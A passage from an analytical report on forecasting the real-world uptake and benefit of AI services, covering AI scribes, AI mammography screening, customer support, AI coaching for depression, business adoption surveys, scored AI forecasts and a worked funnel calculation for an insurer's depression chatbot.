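Much of the difference comes from how often doctors used the tool. The UCLA physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their appointments. If all of Nabla's time saving came from those appointments, it cut note time in each by roughly 30%, still less than half the simulated figure. Real notes are also messier, and doctors have to correct the drafts. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review of the randomised trials, mentions clinically significant errors in them.

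So people who are paid to do a job may still not use a tool for it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* says the benefits are greatest among heavy users, usually defined as people who use a scribe for at least 60 to 70% of their notes. Companies that quote savings for heavy users do much the same as app makers who quote results for people who finished the course.

#### Less burnout than the minutes can explain

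Doctors report feeling much better with a scribe, even when it saves little time. In the UCLA trial, scores on a task-load scale fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. DAX had the larger reduction even though it saved no measurable time. The Wisconsin clinicians were less exhausted, but their sense of professional fulfilment did not improve significantly.

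A scribe may make work less tiring without making it shorter, since a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient. Some of the improvement may also come from expectation, because doctors knew whether they had the scribe and the control group had no sham one. The time logs don't depend on anyone's expectations, so they are the safer basis for forecasting savings.

Studies without random assignment report some of the most striking results. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days, but it had no control group. A larger study compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians and found modest time savings. Its senior author, quoted in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*,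 thought the savings were unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout reported in other studies.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden* pooled the studies of documentation time and found an average saving of 0.24 standard deviations, but the uncertainty ranged from a large saving to a substantial loss of time. Most of the evidence came from two products, DAX and Abridge. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* notes that its trial was short and took place at a single academic centre. A forecaster could reasonably expect an AI scribe to save doctors about 10% of their note time at first, and more if they come to use it for most appointments.

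### AI that reads mammograms

The strongest evidence for AI used by staff comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, software scored scans for their risk of cancer. One radiologist then read each scored scan, or two if its score was among the highest. The software uses image recognition, an older kind of AI than the models behind chatbots.

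Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The detection rate can rise because screening misses fewer dangerous cancers or because it finds more cancers that would never have caused harm. The 12% figure is better evidence of whether screening missed fewer dangerous cancers. Interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

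The Swedish software avoided most of the steps where digital therapeutics lost people. Women came for screening as they always had. Every scan in the AI group went through the software, so its use did not depend on a doctor choosing to turn it on. It also replaced the second reading, which the screening service was already paying for.

The labour saving won't apply everywhere. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is often no second reading to remove. American clinics might still gain the extra accuracy, but a forecast that applied the 44% saving to them would be much too high.

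### Customer support

In the best-known measurement outside health care, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, but the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

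The Swedish payments company Klarna tried to go further by having AI deal with customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

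Klarna kept using the assistant, however, even after reversing its staffing policy. That November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before. A forecaster in early 2024 would have been right to predict that AI would answer most of Klarna's chats, but wrong to predict that Klarna would no longer need to hire support staff.

Customer support also gives quick feedback. A company can tell within days whether a customer's problem is solved or the customer has to come back, while a clinic may wait months to learn whether a patient's depression has lifted.

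### Whether AI can be the coach

If generative AI could do what a coach does, guided programmes might cost little more than unguided ones. Some of a coach's job can be automated, since programmes with automated reminders and encouragement did better than those without. In trials that compared human and automated guidance directly, human guidance reduced symptoms by only about 0.1 standard deviations more, though its advantage in completion was closer to 0.3. Nearly all of that automation was simpler than current AI.

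Lay guides do about as well as clinicians, possibly because coaching takes little expertise, in which case a language model could probably do it. Another possible explanation is that patients keep going because a person expects them to, and they may not mind disappointing a chatbot. The fall in HabitWorks use after discharge fits the second explanation better, but those patients also lost the structure of a day programme.

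Making company or help available isn't enough. In *Internet-delivered unguided psychodynamic vs. cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression symptoms*, a large trial, adding a discussion forum for participants did not improve results and may have made them slightly worse. Some depression programmes offer support only to people who ask for it, and in the one trial that reported how many asked, 7% did. An AI coach would probably have to start the conversation itself, as a human coach does.

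The trials of generative AI so far don't show whether it can replace a human coach. In one small mindfulness trial, people practised more regularly with a generative platform than with a simpler chatbot, but no human coach took part. Limbic's system scored higher than human therapists on skill, but only over a single session, and most of a coach's value lies in keeping patients engaged for several weeks.

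A useful trial would give everyone the same programme and the same brief conversation with staff at the start, and randomly assign them to no further support, a generative AI coach or a human coach. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between the AI and human coaches would take about 1,600 people in each group, ten times as many as in the whole trial of generative and scripted Woebot.

Even a good AI coach would not eliminate staff costs, because somebody has to respond when a patient is in danger. Clinicians supervise Limbic's Unpacked, for example. If a clinician at $100 an hour spent five minutes a week on each patient for eight weeks, supervision would cost about $67 per patient, almost as much as the lay coach the AI replaced. The saving therefore depends mainly on how many patients one clinician can safely supervise.

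## Whether generative AI belongs in the same comparison

Clinics adopted AI scribes far more readily than prescription apps, but a generative chatbot sold as a treatment still needs trials, regulatory approval and a payer, much as Pear's apps did. The record of digital therapeutics is therefore likely to predict some uses of generative AI better than others. Forecasters have a well-tested method for learning from past cases, and the hardest part is deciding which cases to include.

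### Forecasting from similar cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. Everyone guessed that the work would take about two more years, but it took eight. After the team made its guesses, Kahneman asked its curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert had guessed two years like everyone else, but now recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

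In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended a way to avoid this mistake. A forecaster chooses a reference class, finds out how its outcomes varied, and only then adjusts for what is special about the new case. The less reliable the information about the new case, the closer the forecast should stay to the class average. Kahneman later called this the outside view. People who take the inside view forecast from the details of their own plan, as Pear did when it gave a reason why each of its steps would improve.

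Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a planning tool. He and his colleagues found that railways cost on average about 45% more than planned and carried about half the passengers forecast. Under 2004 British guidance based on this work, transport planners were to add 57% to the estimated cost of a rail project to keep the risk of going over budget to one in five.

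Reference class forecasting suits railways because planners have built many of them and can check the accounts. Generative AI has no comparable set of completed cases, and each product belongs to several reference classes. A hospital chatbot for people with diabetes is medical software, a new tool for nurses, and a version of something patients already use at home. The track records of those three classes differ widely, and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

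A narrow class contains similar cases but few of them. All three listed makers of prescription apps failed, but three cases are too few to show that the next is certain to fail. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives four failures in five, or 80%. This estimate still treats the companies as independent, although they all ran out of money in the same market slump.

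### The past cases on offer

Electronic health records are the closest precedent for software that clinical staff have to use. In 2008, only 9% of American hospitals had even a basic system. Congress then offered hospitals and doctors more than $30 billion to adopt electronic records and reduced Medicare payments to those that didn't. By 2015, 84% of hospitals had a basic system. RAND researchers had estimated in 2005 that electronic records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year, but in 2013 two of their colleagues wrote that the savings had not appeared. Doctors in a 2016 study spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients, and clinics now buy AI scribes partly to reduce that work.

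Telehealth (appointments by video or phone) grew because the rules changed. Medicare patients had about 840,000 such appointments in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, after the pandemic led Medicare to lift most of its limits on paying for them. Video calls had hardly changed. Use later fell well below the peak but stayed far above the 2019 level.

Consumer internet products can grow without anyone's permission. Facebook took about eight years to reach a billion monthly users, and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users within three years. But a forecaster who uses Facebook as the comparison has picked a success from a class that also includes all the phone apps that lost nearly all their users within three months.

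IBM's Watson Health is the best-known failure of medical AI. Watson was a question-answering computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM set out to turn it into an adviser on cancer treatment. MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Texas, spent $62 million on one such project, according to a university audit, and shelved it before doctors had used it to treat patients. The hospital had meanwhile switched to a new records system, and the team had not adapted the tool to work with it. In 2018 STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice from a related product, which IBM had trained on a small number of invented patients. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health data companies, and in 2022 it sold most of the business for a reported price of just over $1 billion.

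| Past cases | What a forecaster would expect of AI in services |
|---|---|
| Digital therapeutics | Good trials, few lasting users, and payers that refuse or pay little |
| Electronic health records | Nearly universal use within a decade if the government pays, with savings late or missing |
| Telehealth | Little use until a payment rule changes, then a jump that partly lasts |
| Consumer internet products | Hundreds of millions of users for a few products, almost none for the rest |
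| Watson Health | An impressive demonstration, expensive pilots, then a sale at a loss |

Only part of Watson's failure still applies fully to generative AI. Watson coped badly with the abbreviations and free text in medical records, which current language models read easily. Better models would have helped less with the change of records system, or with a hospital's doubts about advice it couldn't check. A forecaster who uses Watson as a base rate for generative AI should therefore give its technical failures less weight, but not its deployment problems. The adjustment is smaller for digital therapeutics, because most of the apps did what their makers had designed them to do.

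### The argument that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society profoundly, over decades. They call it "normal" because they think it will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, at a speed set mainly by people and institutions.

In slides based on the essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a large language model. Companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Individuals start using the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model speeds up only the stages that the model was holding back. Narayanan also warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it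 is useful.

Electric power is the essay's main historical example. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came roughly 40 years after the first power stations opened, when owners put motors in individual machines and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work. The essay's medical example is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

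*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the follow-up to the essay, adds that some institutions barely adapt. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the last century, although everyone can see the harm from the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's sympathy for their view. This is consistent, because their argument is about what happens after a model exists. It also means that only evidence from deployment can test the argument, and they offer few dates to test it against. They say 2027 will be much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

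They did make two predictions about capability. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is easier to check because tournaments score forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, far too small a gap to rule out chance. The gap had been 20 points in the spring of 2025. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The forecasting prediction still holds if "meaningfully outperform" means a clear lead, but it may not for much longer. If it fails, that would do little to weaken the argument about hospitals and factories.

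A more serious objection concerns the reference class. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The logic is sound, because a technology that starts slowly may later spread at unprecedented speed. Slow early results therefore can't settle the matter. It would be more useful to know whether benefits in services grow as the models improve.

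### The argument that AI is different

Generative AI differs from a digital therapeutic at particular steps of the funnel, partly because one product serves many purposes. Suppose each purpose has a 5% chance of being valuable to a given person. A single-purpose app keeps 5% of the people who try it, while an assistant with 20 independent purposes has a 64% chance of offering each person at least one they value. Real purposes are not independent, so the advantage is smaller, but it helps explain why people return to general assistants more often than to therapy apps.

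People also began using assistants before any institution had bought them. Nobody had to prescribe ChatGPT or put it on a list of covered products, so OpenAI skipped the steps at which Pear lost half its prescriptions and then half its payments. Staff and patients can use assistants while their hospitals and employers wait for evidence.

The models also improve within months. In 2018, Pear sold a programme that researchers had tested in a trial published in 2014. The company behind an AI assistant, by contrast, can replace its model without the user installing anything. A forecaster who tried a tool a year ago and found it useless may have learned little about the current version.

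Finally, agents (AI systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own) can do tasks for the user. MoodGYM's users had to work through the exercises themselves, while an agent might rebook an appointment after a one-sentence request. But in cognitive behavioural therapy, much of the benefit probably comes from the patient's own practice, which an agent can't do for them.

### What the surveys show

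Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Census Bureau used to ask American firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025, it revised its main questions to ask about use in any business function (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) imply that just under 10% of firms said yes to the old question in 2025. About 18% said yes to the new one at the end of the year, and much of that increase must come from the change in wording.

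| Source | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census, reported December 2026 | US establishments using AI in any business function | 25% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees using it daily | 16% |
| Executives in four countries, published 2026 | Firms actively using AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Organisations regularly using AI in at least one function | nearly 90% |
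| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Organisations reporting any effect on operating profit | 37% |

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the 25% figure, and the employee figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, published the last two figures in August 2026 in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

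Much of the gap between 25% and the higher figures comes from company size. The trade site TechInformed notes that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but only 26.6% of employment. A count of firms gives a two-person bakery as much weight as a hospital chain. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. The 32% figure is the better guide for forecasting how many people will encounter AI at work.

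The Census share of American businesses using AI has risen by about seven percentage points in a year on the same question. At that rate, half would be using it around mid-2030. American hospitals adopted basic electronic records faster, at about 11 points a year, though they had government money. On this measure, AI looks like a normal technology that is spreading fairly quickly.

#### Workers ahead of their employers

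Use by individuals better supports the argument against the comparison, because employees can start using AI on their own, and prescription apps could not spread this way. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms had put it into a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, employees were using AI that the firm had not adopted.

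The depth of use is less impressive. Gallup's 53% would include an employee who asked a chatbot to improve three emails in a year. Fewer than a third of those users, 16% of all employees, used AI every day. Daily use has grown slowly. Kemp reported in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that it was 15% in the second quarter of 2026, and it was 16% in August. Most firms have also used AI for only a few purposes so far. The Census researchers found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions, and that the most common tasks were writing, analysing documents and searching for information.

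#### Better models and the same profits

The McKinsey survey comes closest to testing whether benefits follow capability. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026 the models improved a great deal. The share of organisations scaling up AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, and the share of large organisations doing so with agents rose from 27% to 40%. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at about 37%. The share reporting a large effect, at least 5% of operating profit, was also flat, at about 6%, which is some evidence that the average effect did not rise either.

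Eight in ten respondents who used AI said that it had made them personally more productive. They probably overestimated the gain somewhat, because doctors with AI scribes also felt a bigger difference than the time logs showed. Some of the saved time may go into work that brings in no extra money. One in five organisations had limited its use of AI because of running costs.

Yotzov and colleagues found a similar gap. More than 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on either employment or productivity over the previous three years, but executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, a useful but not transformative gain.

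The electrification of factories suggests that profits should go to firms that reorganise their work. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations with large profit effects had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the rest. That agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but the first group had only 92 respondents, and well-run companies may be better both at reorganising and at making money. Gallup's surveys suggest that few workplaces have reorganised to that extent. In May 2026, 14% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how people there worked. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users reported spending less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort.

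These results fit the health records precedent better than the digital therapeutics one. Organisations are buying the tools and people are using them, but the financial benefit is delayed. One year of flat profits is not enough to tell whether the delay will last three years or thirty.

### Where forecasts were too low and where they were too high

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

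Some forecasts were far too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and thought this forecast bolder than most. Models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

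| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| US businesses using AI in late 2026 (their own plans six months earlier) | 22.7% | 25.0% |
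| Organisations cutting staff because of AI over a year (McKinsey respondents) | 32% | 14% |

The table's largest underestimate was for FrontierMath, where the forecast was a third of the true score. The revenue forecast was wrong mainly about timing, since companies passed the figure about five months early. The two forecasts of use were about 10% and 30% too low. Only the forecast for staff cuts was too high, at more than twice the actual figure. The Census researchers found AI-related cuts to be even rarer, at just 2% of firms, probably because their sample includes so many small ones.

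Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They underestimated what AI could do and what people would pay for it, but they were roughly right about the economy as a whole.

Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Annualised revenue also overstates what a company will earn if customers leave, because it is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

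Businesses' forecasts of their own AI adoption have improved. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared American businesses' plans for using AI with their actual use six months later. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and most recently close to plan. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error within two percentage points. Fewer than 6% of firms were using AI in 2024, so an error of two points was about a third of the total. Pear, by comparison, planned a 31-fold rise in sales over two years.

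A smaller scorecard shows the same split between forecasts of capability and forecasts of work, though less clearly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. Three of the four misses were about jobs, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen because they drew attention are a poor sample, but the fourth miss shows that forecasts of capability can also be too high.

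AI revenue exceeded forecasts while digital therapeutics revenue fell short, partly because insurers wanted proof that patients did better, whereas people subscribe to an AI assistant if they find it useful. Revenue from assistants can therefore grow quickly while nobody knows how much they improve anyone's health, so forecasters can't treat those sales as evidence of a health benefit.

Raising every AI forecast because of Todd's result would repeat the mistake investors made with digital therapeutics, which was to assume that a strong result at one step carries over to the next. Applying Pear's base rate to everything would have been the opposite mistake and would have missed ChatGPT's success. An AI company that wants Medicare to pay for treating depression is mostly comparable to the digital therapeutics companies, however capable its model is. For an AI scribe that a hospital buys to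 save its doctors' time, electronic health records are the better precedent, and the main doubt is whether the hospital will ever see the savings.

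## Building a forecast for an AI service

Once a forecaster has chosen which past cases to learn from, most of the rest is arithmetic. Pear was right to multiply the rates at each step of the funnel, but those rates should come from the records of past users instead of a company's hopes. In the example below, an insurer wants to know how much a purpose-built chatbot would help its members with depression.

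### Fix the outcome, the population and the date

Like a market forecast, this forecast can be scored only if the insurer names the people it covers, the result it counts and the date of the check. For example, the insurer might take the 150,000 members who have a depression diagnosis on 1 January 2027 and predict how many will recover by the end of the year who would not have recovered without the chatbot. Recovery might mean a score below 5 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question form scored from 0 to 27.

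The result can depend on the choice of questionnaire, as it did in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, where the chatbots beat no treatment only on the PHQ-9. A forecaster who chooses the questionnaire after seeing the results can often find one that makes the forecast look right.

### Write out the funnel

The benefit of a service is the product of four numbers:

Extra benefit = people eligible × share who start × share who continue × extra benefit per continuing user

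Each share is of the people who reached the previous step, and the last number excludes any benefit people would have had anyway. All the percentages and recovery rates in this table are assumptions.

| | Purpose-built chatbot | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Members with depression | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Share who start | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those who continue | 20% | 50% |
| Extra recoveries per 100 continuing users | 15 | 5 |
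| Extra recoveries | 450 | 1,125 |

With the chatbot, 15,000 members start, 3,000 continue and 450 recover who otherwise would not have. A forecaster who applied the 15 in 100 to every eligible member would predict 22,500 recoveries, 50 times as many.

The assistant helps each user a third as much as the chatbot does but produces two and a half times as many recoveries, because 22,500 people keep using it. With that many users, it would produce as many recoveries as the chatbot even if it helped only two in 100 of them.

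A forecaster outside the insurer also needs to estimate the chance that the insurer adopts the product at all, because good results don't guarantee adoption. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) examined 73 randomised trials in which American city departments tested nudges (small changes such as a reminder or a simpler letter). The departments adopted the nudge after only 27% of the trials. If the insurer had the same 27% chance of adopting the chatbot, the expected benefit would fall from 450 recoveries to about 120.

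### Put a range on each step

The assumed 10% for starting the chatbot is somewhat optimistic. *Personalized Help-Seeking Web Application for Chinese-Speaking International University Students* reports that 1% to 8% of students usually take up digital mental health programmes offered by researchers, with a high of 16.9%. Members with a diagnosis may be more likely to start, because most students are not depressed. A range of 1% to 17% allows for either typical student uptake or higher uptake.

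The American health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 16% of adults, and 14% of insured adults, had asked AI about their mental health in the past year. People with a mental health condition are more likely to do so. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites surveys of this group that found rates of 38% in the Netherlands and 49% in the United States. These estimates for assistants range from 14% to 49%.

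*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports that 35.2% of a commercial online panel aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health support at least once a week. KFF found that 28% of people aged 18 to 29 and 18% of those aged 30 to 49 had done so over a whole year. Weekly users can't outnumber yearly users, so the panel probably attracted unusually keen users of AI. KFF's figures are the safer starting point because it recruited its respondents at random.

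The review by Fleming and colleagues supports a forecast that 7% to 42% of users will continue with a chatbot, based on the shares of people who made moderate use of self-help programmes outside trials. The best figures for assistants come from two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65.5% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice did so at least monthly in early 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 42.8% in November 2025. Asking for advice once a month takes much less commitment than following a course of therapy.

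The denominator needs checking too. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) studied Mental, an app aimed at men. Of the 5,082 paying users in the analysis, 69.4% came back after their first session. Those 3,528 people were only 22.5% of the app's 15,659 American users. Some non-paying users may also have returned, which would put the return rate for all users between the two percentages.

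### Correct trial results for ordinary use

Trials overstate use about fourfold, so perhaps only 15% of ordinary users would reach the minimum. That is close to the 20% assumed here, but the fourfold correction is imprecise. Baumel and colleagues based it on 11 comparisons, with an interquartile range of 4.49.

The benefit per user needs a different correction, because an intention-to-treat result already counts the people who quit. Among participants who completed the minimum, the effect of depression apps was perhaps 0.45. If 20 in 100 people would recover without help, an effect of that size raises recoveries to about 35 in 100, which gives the 15 extra recoveries per 100 used for the chatbot. The average for all participants is about nine extra people benefiting in every 100, and multiplying that by the share who continue would count the quitters twice.

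Even the 15 may be too high. *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (List, 2026) calls the loss of effect when a programme expands a "voltage drop". The causes include chance results that were never real, participants who differ from the wider population, and costs that rise with size. For example, the American preschool programme Head Start, inspired by the successful Perry Preschool Project, serves nearly a million children a year, but its modest gains in test performance had largely faded by third grade. List estimates that 50 to 90% of results across many fields shrink at scale. This range covers how many results shrink, not by how much, so it can't go straight into the formula.

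Research on nudges gives an idea of how much smaller effects can be at scale than in published trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared 26 published trials with 126 trials that two government "nudge units" ran on more than 23 million people. The published nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the government units, about a sixth as much.

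A forecaster should cut the result of a single small trial heavily and the average of 176 app trials much less, rather than dividing every result by six. In the final version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Selective publication exaggerates the results of small trials most, and half the published trial groups had fewer than about 500 people.

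DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the government units' results. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the actual figure, but nudge practitioners predicted 1.95. Forecasters can easily draw on this kind of experience by asking staff who have run a similar service what usually happens.

The range runs from six to 20 extra recoveries per 100. The low end uses an effect size of 0.2, about what depression apps achieve against a credible alternative, and the high end uses the 0.59 for internet programmes. ChatGPT's effect in the trial by Kuta and colleagues would give about 14, but those participants had instructions to use it like a therapist three times a week. Ordinary users may gain nothing, so the assistant's range is wider, at 0 to 15. A forecaster worried about harm could start it below zero.

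### Subtract what people would have gained anyway

If 35% of the chatbot's 3,000 continuing users recover, its maker can truthfully report 1,050 recoveries, but 600 of those people would have recovered without it.

The alternative to a chatbot is also changing. If all 3,000 continuing users would otherwise have talked to an assistant, and that would have led to the assumed five extra recoveries per 100 users, the chatbot adds only ten per 100, or 300 recoveries.

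The insurer can't credit the assistant's 1,125 recoveries to a purchase, because most of those members would start using an assistant on their own. If paying for subscriptions raised the share who start from 30% to 33%, it would add about 113 recoveries, a quarter of the chatbot's 450. The chatbot may therefore be the better purchase even if assistants do more for members' health.

### Combine the ranges

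Multiplying the low ends of the chatbot's three input ranges gives about six recoveries, and multiplying the high ends gives about 2,140. Both are unlikely, because all three inputs would have to be at the same extreme.

A better method treats each range as having a 90% chance of containing the true value and uses the geometric mean of its two ends as the middle. For the chatbot, the middles are about 4% starting, 17% continuing and 11 extra recoveries per 100, which give 116 recoveries. The ends of these ranges differ from their middles by factors of 4.1, 2.4 and 1.8. If the inputs vary independently, the forecaster takes the natural logarithms of these factors (1.42, 0.90 and 0.60), squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives 1.78. This converts back to a factor of 5.9, so the combined range runs from 116 divided by 5.9 to 116 multiplied by 5.9, or about 20 to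 690 recoveries.

The original 450 is inside that range, but there is only about a one in ten chance of exceeding it. The average over all the possibilities is about 210, which is higher than the middle because a few very good outcomes pull it up. The average is the better figure to compare with the cost.

These ranges may still be too narrow. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, programming students estimated how long projects would take and how sure they were. Almost half the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of their estimates. Splitting the projects into smaller tasks did not help.

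### Which input matters most

Doubling any input doubles the result, so some inputs matter more than others only because they are more uncertain. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their initial values.

| Input | Assumed | Range | Extra recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: start | 10% | 1–17% | 45–765 |
| Chatbot: continue | 20% | 7–42% | 158–945 |
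| Chatbot: extra recoveries per 100 | 15 | 6–20 | 180–600 |
| Assistant: start | 30% | 14–49% | 525–1,838 |
| Assistant: continue | 50% | 43–66% | 968–1,485 |
| Assistant: extra recoveries per 100 | 5 | 0–15 | 0–3,375 |

For the chatbot, the most uncertain input is the share of people who start using it. The high end of its range is 17 times the low end, and most of the range is below the assumed 10%, so weak uptake is the most likely reason for a very poor result. Better retention could raise the result furthest above 450. For the assistant, the result depends almost entirely on whether it helps. The insurer would learn most about the chatbot by inviting a few thousand members to use it, and most about the assistant by running a randomised trial.

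### Objections to multiplying

#### Too many steps

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's reasoning would then have given Trump a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%, and he won the nomination.

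One mistake is to judge each stage by how things look today instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have gone well. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than people first thought. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so every added stage lowers the overall estimate.

This problem affects the shares in the formula less than it affects one-off events, because the shares are measured among people who reached the step before. Suppose a chatbot needs FDA authorisation, insurance coverage and clinics willing to use it, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives 12.5%. But an authorised chatbot probably has good evidence and a well-funded maker, which might make coverage 70% likely, and clinics might then be 80% likely to use it, which raises the total to 28%. Where possible, the forecaster should use the record of products that reached the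 same step. For example, 34 of the 50 German apps whose trial period had ended won a permanent listing.

Few studies have tested whether splitting up a question improves forecasts, as *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* points out. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting improved estimates for nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not for six that were more ordinary. Estimating recoveries from a new AI service is closer to the first kind of problem. If a combined rate for several steps is known, such as the 0.5% of MoodGYM's registrants who reached its last module, the forecaster should check the product of the separate rates against it.

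#### Steps that move together

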